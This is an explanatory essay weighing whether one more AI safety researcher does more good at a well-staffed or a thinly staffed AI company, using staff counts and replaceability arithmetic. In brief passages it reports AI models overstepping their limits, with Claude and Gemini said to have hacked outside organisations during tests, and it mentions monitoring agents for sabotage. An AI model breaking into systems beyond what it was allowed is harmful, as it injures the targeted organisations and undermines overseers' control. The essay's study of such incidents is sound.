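# Where one more AI safety researcher adds most: well-staffed or thinly staffed companies

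## What does it mean to ask where one more safety researcher adds most?

AI safety researchers try to reduce the harm AI systems may do, especially severe harm, such as when a system escapes its operators' control or helps somebody build a weapon. Many work at the companies that develop the most advanced systems, and those companies differ considerably in how many safety researchers they employ. Suppose one researcher has two job offers. One is from Anthropic, which makes Claude, where she would work on a large safety staff that many others want to join. The other is from xAI, which makes Grok, or from Meta, where by reputation she would have few colleagues doing the same work. She wants to take the job where she would lower the risk more.

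### The companies in December 2026

All three companies now answer to shareholders. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a system act according to human values and intent), as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

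Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It bought the social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, according to UA.News' *The Tesla-SpaceX Merger* (2026). SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June, and by the third quarter its AI segment, which also rents out computing capacity, had become its largest source of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. The unit, still more familiar as xAI, became SpaceXAI in July and then SpaceXSI, a name Musk announced in October after President Trump had asked technology companies to use the term "super intelligence", as Frank explained in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026).

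Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, builds Meta's most advanced models, called Muse. The core group that builds them has fewer than 200 people, perhaps closer to 100, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), and it relies on a far larger number of engineers elsewhere in the company. Wang wrote in November that he and Mark Zuckerberg had made safety "a top focus" and had held back the launch of Muse for months. This is Meta's own account, published in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

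### The two opening positions

People who worry about the same risks disagree over which offer the researcher should take. Those who favour the thinly staffed company argue that one more researcher changes little at Anthropic, which already has plenty of people who will put sensible safeguards in place, while xAI or Meta may have almost nobody who would do it without her. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagined ten worried employees inside an otherwise careless company and concluded that "ten is much better than zero". He would like every major developer to have at least some staff who work hard on the problem, even on a minimal budget. Mark Xu made a similar case in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, but he compared Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which has an established safety team, so his argument only partly applies to xAI and Meta.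 Those who favour the well-staffed company answer that strong researchers in one place make one another better, that Anthropic probably gives each of them more to work with, and that a handful of people without backing from the top will get little done. They add that a further push may actually succeed at a company that already takes safety seriously.

### Marginal, average and counterfactual value

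The question is what the next person to join would add, and much confusion comes from answering it with facts about the people already there. Suppose the yearly work of a safety staff of 100 is worth 1,000 units on some scale of harm averted, an average of 10 units per member. If a 101st member would raise the total to 1,004, her marginal value, the difference that one more person makes, is 4 units. Feng, writing about how to compare causes, describes marginal impact as the gradient of a curve that plots results against resources; the average is the curve's height divided by the resources used. A team's fine record is evidence about its average, which can be far above or below what the next recruit would add.

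The counterfactual value of taking a job is what happens if a person takes it, minus what would have happened otherwise. It differs from marginal value whenever somebody else would have filled the post. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money), gives an example from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the post down, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her counterfactual contribution is smaller than 100 lives.

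Return to the staff of 100, and suppose that the company has money for exactly one more post and a runner-up who would add 3 units where the researcher would add 4. The staff grows to 101 whether or not she accepts. Her counterfactual value at that desk is then 1 unit, the gap between her and the runner-up. If the desk would stay empty without her, it is the full 4. (The runner-up, once displaced, goes to work somewhere else, and a complete account has to follow him there.)

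For a researcher with offers from Anthropic and xAI, "otherwise" means taking the other job, so she has to compare the difference she would make at each company. She could also decline both. Xu thinks the choice between an AI developer and an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, probably matters more than the choice among developers. He warns that working at a developer could hold back her later career if the wider world came to see people who had done so as corrupted, for instance after an AI disaster. The dispute over staffing assumes she has already chosen to work at a company.

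### Neglectedness

Much of the pull of the thinly staffed company comes from the idea of neglectedness: a problem on which few people work offers more to the next person who takes it up. The idea belongs to a framework that 80,000 Hours and others use to compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It resembles a checklist, but *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* points out that it is really an equation. In its usual form, with staff as the resource, it runs:

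good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in staff) × (percentage increase in staff ÷ extra person)

Adding one person increases a staff of 10 by 10 per cent and a staff of 200 by half of one per cent. If the problem were equally important at both companies, and equally responsive to each percentage increase in staff, the extra person would add twenty times as much on the smaller team.

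Those are big assumptions. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglectedness is a weak guide wherever other people share one's values, are well informed and act somewhat rationally. Such people have presumably taken the good openings already, and an opening they have all passed over may have something wrong with it. How far this applies to safety researchers depends on why they choose the companies they do. Xu suspects that Anthropic attracts more of them than would be ideal, simply because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work. He had also heard that many join it without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. If he is right, a shortage of safety researchers at xAI is weaker evidence against working there than it would be if researchers chose carefully where they could add most.

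*Against neglectedness* objects that the framework fails where work does comparatively little good until all the parts are in place, and that it ignores how steeply returns fall. A related question, raised in a reply to Xu, is whether safety at an AI company is an O-ring process or a Swiss-cheese process. In an O-ring process, one failed part ruins the whole, as a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, so a good researcher among careless colleagues may prevent no harm. In a Swiss-cheese process, every layer has holes but stops some of what the other layers let through, so even the first layer she adds prevents some harm.

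### Four kinds of safety work

Safety staff do several different jobs, and the better offer for one of them can be the worse offer for another.

Exportable research is research that a company publishes or shares so that other companies can use it, such as a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. One of Xu's respondents said that once such work is public, its origin shouldn't count much against it. The employer then matters because it affects what the researcher can produce and publish, which gives a large, well-equipped team an obvious advantage. Another respondent guessed, without being sure, that Anthropic gives its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher than Google DeepMind does. Shlegeris argues that if several companies are level and some are careless, safety staff at the careless ones should stop producing research for everyone's benefit, since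 people elsewhere can do that, and concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company. If a careless company is well ahead, he suggests that its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can adopt.

Implementation work puts safeguards, tests and procedures into effect inside one company. An outsider can design a system that monitors AI agents for sabotage, but somebody with access to the company's code has to install it and keep it running. Shlegeris sees the sharpest difference between employers in this kind of work. Depending on their skills, he usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to implement reasonable techniques that the benefit of one more seems to him "way lower". He thinks Anthropic may still be a sensible place to do exportable research.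 On his view, then, the researcher with two offers cannot rank them until she knows what work she would do at each company.

Testing and public reporting means examining models for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour and telling outsiders the results. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company declined to name. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test. KTVU lists both cases. Meta also published an account of its testing, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, in April 2026. Such reports depend on staff who can read the records and a company that will allow publication. A tester at a company that would otherwise test less thoroughly could reveal facts that no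 outsider can obtain, or the company could prevent her from doing so. One commenter on Shlegeris observed that a very irresponsible developer might block publication, or stop the research before it began, but might equally ignore evidence produced elsewhere. The commenter did not know how to reconcile these two points, and doing so probably requires knowing the particular company.

A safety researcher can also influence what a company trains and when it releases a model. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 over safety concerns its own researchers had raised. A single decision of that size could outweigh years of research, though outsiders can rarely credit it to any one employee. Xu gives influence a good deal of weight, and finds it possible, but not very plausible, that a safety researcher's impact comes mostly from the research itself.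 One critic thought that research productivity probably matters more, and that Google DeepMind is not clearly the better place even for influence, because it is much larger and more bureaucratic than Anthropic. Another hoped that Anthropic could become the one developer with a good enough safety culture and saw no such prospect at DeepMind. The first critic's argument about size makes Meta look unpromising too, unless the small group around Wang makes decisions the way a small company would.

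### Four quantities

For each kind of work the comparison turns on how much the person produces, how much of it others would have done anyway, how likely the company is to use it, and how far it reaches beyond the company. A rough formula connects them:

value = q × (1 − r) × (u + e)

Here q is the researcher's output, measured by how much it would lower the risk at one company that adopted all of it, and r is the share of that output that others would have produced anyway. In addition, u is the chance that her own company uses the work, and e is the expected use elsewhere, counted in companies of similar risk. The value of e can be well above 1 for a published method that several developers adopt, but it is close to zero for a safeguard that fits only one company's systems.

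Some invented figures illustrate the formula. Suppose the researcher does implementation work and none of it reaches other companies. At Anthropic, she produces 10 units of work, others would have done 80 per cent of it without her, and the company has a 90 per cent chance of using it, which gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.8. At xAI, she produces only 6 units because she lacks colleagues and computing power, others would have done 10 per cent of it, and the company has a 30 per cent chance of using it, which gives 6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.62. The two results are close. xAI's figure would rise to 2.7, 50 per cent above Anthropic's, if the chance of xAI using her work were 50 per cent, and would fall to 0.54, less than a third of Anthropic's, if that chance were 10 per cent.

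The comparison changes for exportable research, because r is then likely to be high at both companies. At Anthropic a runner-up would take the job, and at xAI somebody at another institution may publish the same result. If r were equal at the two companies, it would cancel out. Then, with the original outputs and chances of use, and with two other companies adopting the method in either case, a researcher would add about twice as much at Anthropic as at xAI (10 × 2.9 against 6 × 2.3).

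These quantities are related. Leaders who withhold computing power reduce both what a researcher produces and the chance that anyone uses her work, and a company that nobody else wants to join for safety work may also be one that would ignore her. The danger of a company's models matters too. If xAI's models carried twice the risk of Anthropic's, each safeguard used at xAI would count twice as much. No company publishes any of these figures. The closest public substitutes are the numbers of safety staff and applicants, which mainly help estimate r.

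## How many people work on safety at each company, and how many want to?

The leading AI companies do not say how many safety staff they employ. When four of them declined to supply figures for Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, for an estimate. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4 per cent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119.

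Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who seemed to do safety work. It defined that work broadly, including training models to follow human values, protecting them from intruders and trying to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. The firm also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, schemes that pay people for reporting flaws. A researcher choosing between two offers could not count some of these people as colleagues. The search also missed people who keep a low profile online, and Olson accepts that it probably missed some relevant staff at every company.

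OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. xAI did not reply. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, so 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since an engineer who spends her days making Claude harder to misuse may have the same job title as one who makes it faster. If Anthropic is right, neglectedness is a weaker reason to join it.

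Olson treats headcount as a measure of how much the companies care. She adds that one person wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page set of moral guidelines for Claude. She also says that a core team of about a dozen, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. She cites these as examples of how few people the companies assign to the work they are proudest of, but they also show that headcount is a poor guide to results.

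### OpenAI

A better-informed figure for OpenAI came out in court. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety. Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups he described:

- a safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
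- a preparedness team, which deals with the company's framework for severe risks
- an alignment team, which helps train models to act according to human values
- a model policy team, which writes the specification of how the models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations.

Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, but 200 is a round number from a director of a company defending itself in court, and The Verge's report does not break it down by team. A researcher who wants colleagues in alignment would need to know how many of the 200 work on that rather than writing policy or investigating misuse. Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of two groups OpenAI had dissolved. One was the superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power in 2023.

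His testimony allows a rough guess at the figure for Google DeepMind. Subtracting Anthropic's 119, OpenAI's 200 and a few people at xAI from Glass.ai's total of 373 leaves about 50. OpenAI had told Olson that the estimate was too low, so Glass.ai presumably found fewer than 200 people there, and DeepMind's figure would be above 50. The guess combines two counts that used different definitions, so it could easily be far off.

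OpenAI has since split up its preparedness team and moved the specialists in biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article says the change has some merit, because a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, and because the analysts now sit next to the engineers. It also questions whether anybody will have enough standing when a model next reaches a critical threshold. Such a move can make safety staff harder for outsiders to count even if their number stays the same, which is the difficulty Anthropic raised about its own figure.

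### xAI

Glass.ai's total of 373 includes xAI, but the column does not give the number who work there. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the *Washington Post* reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two people familiar with the company. They contrasted this with the dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok.

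The figure of two or three people therefore covers one team, and xAI had other people whose work Glass.ai would have called safety. Its social network, X, had its own safety teams, which repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI. A small group of senior leaders also oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour.

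xAI's job adverts use the word just as loosely. xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations* seeks somebody to lead analysts who act on breaches of the terms of service and process users' appeals. The advert says that the manager will help by "minimizing existential risks", but the experience it prefers includes running a trust and safety team at a social media company. A count that included these analysts would make xAI look much better staffed, without giving a researcher who works on deceptive models anybody to talk to.

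The figure is also out of date. After Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real women around the turn of the year, xAI advertised new posts to expand its safety team. But it was also losing people, and Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led AI safety, left in February 2026, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). xAI has not said whether the team is larger now.

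### Meta

Meta was not one of the four companies in Glass.ai's count. The closest available estimate is from an informal tally in September 2025, which put the alignment and safety group in Meta's superintelligence unit at five people. The same tally listed 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It covered only people doing technical safety research, and its compiler estimated the numbers largely from organisations' websites, so five is a rough figure. Meta's unit was only a few months old at the time.

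The tally is still useful because it shows how much the number of safety staff depends on the definition. This count has 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, while Glass.ai counts 119 at Anthropic and Kolter about 200 at OpenAI. Counting only technical researchers puts Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI, while the broader figures put OpenAI ahead. Some of the difference between counts must come from hiring in the months between them, but a thirteenfold difference at OpenAI is hard to explain by hiring alone.

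The definition of safety staff matters even more at Meta, which pays large numbers of people to moderate Facebook and Instagram. If they counted, Meta would have more safety staff than any of the other companies, but very few moderators could test whether Muse would help somebody build a weapon. The handful of safety staff in Meta's superintelligence unit is the more relevant number for deciding where a safety researcher should work. Meta's statement that safety is a "top focus" does not show how much that group has grown.

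### Three measures of thin staffing

A company can be thinly staffed in absolute numbers, as a share of its employees, or relative to the capability of its models. The table applies all three measures to the figures above. Some entries are only bounds, because the column gives a combined workforce for the four companies and a separate figure only for DeepMind. Subtracting DeepMind's 4,000 from the total leaves 7,000 to 8,000 employees for the other three, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can have had more than 8,000.

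The last column deals with capability, because more capable models generally need more safety staff. A model that can break into a company's network, for example, has to be tested by people who understand such attacks. There is no agreed scale for this, so the column gives each company's break-even point, which is how dangerous its models would have to be, compared with Anthropic's, for the two companies to have the same number of safety staff per unit of danger. A company whose models are more dangerous than that is more thinly staffed than Anthropic.

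| Company | Safety staff | Share of employees | Break-even danger (Anthropic = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 (Kolter, 2026) | at least 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 119 (Glass.ai, 2026) | at least 1.5% | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps 50 or more (by subtraction) | perhaps 1.3% or more | perhaps 0.4 or more |
| Meta | about 5 (informal tally, 2025) | 2.5–5% of the core group; about 0.01% of the company | 0.04 |
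| xAI | 2 or 3 (*Washington Post*, for 2025) | under 1.5% | under 0.03 |

Meta's rank changes most when safety staff are measured by share instead of number. It is next to last by number, but five people in a core group of 100 to 200 would be 2.5 to 5 per cent, possibly a larger share than at OpenAI. The same five are the smallest share in the table if the comparison is with Meta's whole workforce of tens of thousands. The core group is probably the better comparison for somebody who wants to influence how Muse is built. Meta's break-even figure would rise from 0.04 to about 0.13 if the comparison used the 40 technical researchers that the 2025 tally counted at Anthropic.

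xAI does badly however one measures it. Its human data team alone oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers, so two or three people cannot have been more than a tiny part of the workforce. The break-even figure of 0.03 exaggerates the gap, because it sets one specialist team at xAI against Anthropic's safety staff in the broadest sense. Comparing xAI's team with the "dozens" on similar teams elsewhere gives something closer to 0.1. Even then, Grok would have to be less than a tenth as dangerous as Claude before xAI had as many safety staff for the risk it creates.

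OpenAI has the most safety staff, but if its models were more than 1.7 times as dangerous as Anthropic's, it would be more thinly staffed relative to that danger. DeepMind may have the smallest share of safety staff of the three large companies, which somewhat supports Mark Xu's view that safety researchers overlook it in favour of Anthropic.

The number of safety researchers at a company determines how much one more would enlarge the team. In 2025, one more would have enlarged xAI's by a third to a half, while one more at Anthropic would add less than one per cent to its 119. The share of staff who work on safety matters more for influence, since a researcher who is one of three in a company of thousands will rarely be present when somebody makes a decision. Safety staffing relative to the company's AI capability is the best indicator of how much necessary work is left undone, but it is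 the hardest of the three to measure.

### Are the posts at Anthropic oversubscribed?

The argument for joining a thinly staffed company usually assumes that many good people want each safety job at Anthropic. The evidence for this is mostly impressions. Xu suspects that Anthropic attracts too many safety researchers, but doesn't base this on a count of applicants. Buck Shlegeris's point about safeguards concerns Anthropic's current staff, not its applicants.

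"Oversubscribed" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that there are more applicants than places, which is true of almost any well-paid job at a famous company. The argument holds only if Anthropic turns away people who would have done the work nearly as well as those it hires.

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of how many people want to work on safety, whether they come from Anthropic's own fellowships or from training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. If 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 20 places, every programme will report that it accepted 2 per cent of its applicants. Yet if nobody takes two places, 100 people, or 10 per cent, get in somewhere. Acceptance rates also don't measure the quality of the people turned away. A more useful figure would be the number of rejected finalists whom the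 interviewers would have been happy to hire, but employers have little reason to publish it.

The informal tally that gave Meta five people counted about 600 technical safety researchers across all organisations in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Employers found many more people to hire, but the growth does not show how many applicants they turned away or where those applicants would have preferred to work.

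There is slightly more evidence about whether posts stay empty at xAI. About two weeks after the company released Grok 4 in July 2025, an employee wrote on X that its safety team "urgently" needed strong engineers and researchers, The Verge reported. The team had only two or three members for most of that year, so the appeal probably did not bring in many people quickly. That could be because few suitable people applied, but it could equally be because xAI rejected those who did or never approved the posts. Only in the first case would a good applicant have filled a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

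A more recent vacancy is just as hard to interpret. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on 1 June, offers $180,000 to $440,000 a year plus equity for an engineer to work on the safety of Grok's image and video tools. The advert uses the name SpaceXSI for the company, which Musk announced only in October, so it was still in use more than four months later. xAI may have struggled to fill the post, or it may have filled it and kept the advert up to hire more people.

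Many safety researchers could not apply for it, because the advert requires proficiency in Rust, a programming language, and experience of building safety or content moderation systems for consumer products. The post in safety operations is also legally restricted. Under American export controls, applicants must be US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, or be able to obtain government authorisation. A shortage of applicants for posts like these would not mean that xAI was short of people to study whether its models deceive their users, or that it had a job for someone who wanted to do that work. It is unknown how many people apply for Meta's safety posts or how long those posts stay open.

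## How much of the work would someone else have done?

To estimate how much of her work someone else would have done, a researcher needs to know how good the next applicant is, whether the company would hire him if she declined, and where he would work if she accepted. Even a full list of applicants would not tell her all of this. People who choose careers for the good they can do have argued about this question, which they call replaceability, since at least 2012.

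### The argument and its critics

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gave the argument about the surgeon its academic form. In MacAskill's example, a graduate named Sophie could save ten lives a week at a charity, but her replacement would save perhaps nine, so her contribution is one. The nine lives are only an illustration. In what he considers a conservative estimate for a typical graduate, he assumes that half the benefit of her charity job would happen anyway. On that assumption, Sophie would contribute five lives a week instead of one, so the estimate of her contribution depends heavily on a figure he had to guess.

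*Replaceability* (Christiano, 2013) describes a series of less and less naive ways to judge a job. The simplest is to look at its direct consequences. The next is to ignore them, because somebody else would have done the work. But one more person willing to do a job also lowers its wage a little, so slightly more of that work gets done. The person she displaces takes another job and displaces somebody there, and so on. If workers with the same skills can move freely between jobs, the particular job she picks hardly matters, because other workers change jobs in response. But she does slightly change the mix of motives in the workforce, and with it the kinds of work that people are willing to do.

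Christiano allows an exception for someone whose values are so unusual that she takes jobs nobody else would consider. This may describe a safety researcher at xAI, but it fits less well at Anthropic, where many other applicants probably share her worries.

Benjamin Todd had helped to popularise the idea, but in 2015 he partly retreated from it in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the argument was sound, but it shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the runner-up is free to do good elsewhere. Todd apologised because 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument, which may have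 put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

Ben Kuhn attacked the argument from the employer's side in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Some firms have no fixed number of posts. He gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that in his account hires every qualified person it can find. Somebody who joins such a firm takes nobody's place. For other firms he turns to the textbook model of a labour market, in which the outcome depends on this fraction:

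extra jobs per extra willing worker = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity measures how strongly employers or workers respond to a change in pay. If both respond equally, one more willing worker adds half a job. If employers hire everyone above a fixed standard, demand is infinitely elastic and she adds a full job. Todd replied under Kuhn's post that the usual figure is between 0.2 and 0.8, which reduces a person's impact without making it negligible. Christiano doubted that any hiring standard stays fixed. He expected employers to raise their standards slowly as more good people enter a sector, so that a newcomer displaces someone, though she couldn't identify whom.

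For very specialised work, the figure may be near the top of the range. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* suggests that taking a job at a charity evaluator such as GiveWell may add close to one job overall. Safety research is also specialised, so Anthropic might hire both the researcher and the runner-up. In that case she displaces nobody, and her contribution depends on how much use the larger team has for another researcher.

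### What happens to the runner-up?

Now suppose that each company has only one post to fill. To use invented figures, the researcher would produce 100 units of risk reduction at the crowded company, and the runner-up would produce 92. At the thinly staffed company she would produce 40, and the person hired in her place would produce 10. If we compare her only with her replacement, she adds 8 units at the crowded company and 30 at the thinly staffed one, even though she would get less than half as much done there.

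But if she takes the crowded post, the runner-up works somewhere else and may displace somebody there, who moves on in turn. This is a displacement chain. Let F be the value of everything that follows from the runner-up's move. Taking the crowded post is then worth 8 + F, and it becomes the better choice once F exceeds 22. If she joins the thinly staffed company instead, the person it would otherwise have hired also has to work elsewhere. If he doesn't work on severe risks, his next job probably adds little to safety, so the example leaves it out.

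F is a sum with one term for each move. Suppose the runner-up joins a government institute and produces 70 there, where the next candidate would have produced 60. That candidate instead fills a nonprofit post that would have stayed empty, and produces 20. F is then 10 + 20 = 30, and the researcher adds more at the crowded company, 38 compared with 30. If the candidate leaves the field instead, F is only 10, and the researcher adds more at the thinly staffed company, 30 compared with 18. In the first case, most of the benefit comes from filling the empty nonprofit post, which is two moves away from the researcher, where she doesn't see it.

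The runner-up might also go to the thinly staffed company. Suppose he would produce 36 units there, and the alternative hire would produce 10. F is then 26, and she adds 34 units by taking the crowded post, compared with 30 by taking the other. Together, the two of them would produce 136 units with her at the crowded company and him at the thinly staffed one, and 132 if they swapped. She would produce 8 units more than he would at the crowded company, but only 4 more at the thinly staffed one. If both would accept either job, she should go where her lead over him is larger. This case matters less if Mark Xu is right that safety researchers favour Anthropic because it is a pleasant place to work, since many runners-up would then never consider xAI.

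F could also be negative. A rejected applicant might take a job making AI systems more capable, and if that raises the risk, the researcher has done some harm by displacing him. Even if he stays in safety, people further along the chain are less and less likely to share the researcher's concern with severe risks, so the later terms should count for less. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives a more hopeful example, in which a software developer takes a job at one charity, the next-best candidate goes to a second, and the person displaced there goes to a third, leaving all three with better staff. This holds in AI safety only if the runners-up stay in the field.

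One contributor to the EA Forum ran simulations to see how much it matters to follow the chain. They compared four views of a person's impact:

- The naive view credits her with everything she produces.
- The single-comparison view subtracts what her immediate replacement would have produced, which is how the example first arrived at 8 and 30.
- The replacement view, which comes from baseball statistics, subtracts what somebody barely good enough to work in the field would have produced.
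- The complete view compares the total output of everyone with and without her choice.

Each simulation had two fields of work, A and B. People differed in talent, and some jobs let people achieve more than other jobs did. The most talented people got the best jobs, and people without a job produced nothing. The program then picked an employed person at random from each field, treated the two as one person's prospects in A and B, and recorded which field was better under each view. It did this 10,000 times for each of four set-ups. The table shows how often field A was better under each view.

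| Set-up | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields, each with 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| A has more talented people | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| B has a tenth as many people and jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| B has 2 people per job, A has 10 | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to the researcher's choice. Under the single-comparison view, the small field came out ahead 74 per cent of the time, but under the complete view the two fields were almost even. In a small field the next most talented person tends to be further behind, so each person looks harder to replace. Most of that advantage disappears once you count the rest of the chain. Somebody who prefers a thinly staffed company only because its second-best candidate is weak may be overlooking the rest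 of the chain.

The simulations don't show that the thinly staffed company is the worse choice. In the third row, the small field had as many people per job as the large one, and its jobs were no more valuable, so the model left out the main reasons to think xAI is neglected. The model also kept displaced people in their own field, whereas a runner-up at Anthropic could go anywhere. The percentages show only how often each view led to choosing A, not whether two views did so in the same trials, so a coin toss would have matched the first row. The contributor gave only a 15 per cent chance that the replacement view would noticeably improve the choices of people trying to do good with their careers.

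### Does a long list of applicants mean a close runner-up?

In the example, the crowded company had a runner-up who was 92 per cent as good as the researcher. Even a job with hundreds of applicants may not have a runner-up that good, because it depends on how ability varies among them.

Suppose that n people apply and that their abilities are independent draws from the same distribution. Let P(x) be the chance that a given applicant's ability is below x. A level x lies between the best and second-best applicants when exactly one person is above it and the other n − 1 are below. Adding up the chance of this over all levels gives the expected gap:

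expected gap = ∫ n × P(x)^(n − 1) × [1 − P(x)] dx

If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best applicant leads the runner-up by an average of about 0.54 standard deviations in a pool of 10 and 0.36 in a pool of 100. A standard deviation measures how widely the applicants vary. If their output had a standard deviation of 20 units, the best would produce about 11 units more than the runner-up in the smaller pool and 7 more in the larger, so having ten times as many applicants reduces the lead by only about a third.

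80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated large hiring rounds in a spreadsheet and reported that the gap between top candidates levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. The gap actually keeps shrinking, but extremely slowly. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) includes a proof that for normal draws even the largest gap between neighbouring values tends to zero as the pool grows. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) analysed the same kind of gap in a study of how much companies can charge above cost when they have many competitors. With normal variation, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln n), so going from 10 competitors to 1,000 only about halves it.

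With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the gap between the best and second-best applicants doesn't shrink as the number of applicants grows, because the best applicant's lead has the same distribution however high the second-best scores. *On tail inference in scale-free inhomogeneous random graphs* (2024) restates Rényi's general result that the lead of the highest draw is a single exponential variable for any number of draws. The lead averages one standard deviation among 10 applicants and among 10,000.

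With heavier tails, the gap between the best candidate and the next best grows as the pool grows. A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and that can matter more. 80,000 Hours found this with a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times as productive as the typical person. How fast the gap grows depends on the tail. If the tail exponent that Gabaix and colleagues use were 0.5, a hundred times as many applicants would make the gap about ten times as large. The best candidate for a very popular job would then be harder to replace than the best candidate for an obscure one.

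We don't know which of these distributions describes safety researchers. 80,000 Hours saw evidence that output is normally distributed even in some complex jobs, such as medicine, but suspected that it varies more in research. Applicants probably vary less than the whole population, because people who would do the job badly don't apply and the most accomplished want something more senior.

Employers' impressions suggest large gaps between their first and second choices. In a 2024 survey, staff at effective altruist organisations were willing to give up about $455,000 on average to hire their first choice for a senior post instead of their second, and $1.45 million to avoid leaving the post empty. On those figures, the runner-up supplies about 69 per cent of the value. If that held at the crowded company in the example, the runner-up would produce 69 units instead of 92, and the researcher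 would add 31 there against 30 at the thinly staffed company, even before counting F. But the survey had perhaps seven respondents, who had seen how their first choice turned out and had to guess how their second would have done. They also had a reason to make their jobs sound hard to fill.

If the company is hiring several people at once, as a large safety team often will be, the researcher should be compared with the best applicant it would otherwise reject, rather than with the runner-up. If it hires ten people and she declines, the eleventh-best applicant gets a place. 80,000 Hours found that, with its log-normal distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Some of the ten could still be much harder to replace than others. With exponential variation, the ten would be better than the eleventh applicant by one standard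 deviation on average, but the tenth would be better by only a tenth of that. So the researcher would need to know where she ranked, which she can't learn from a job offer.

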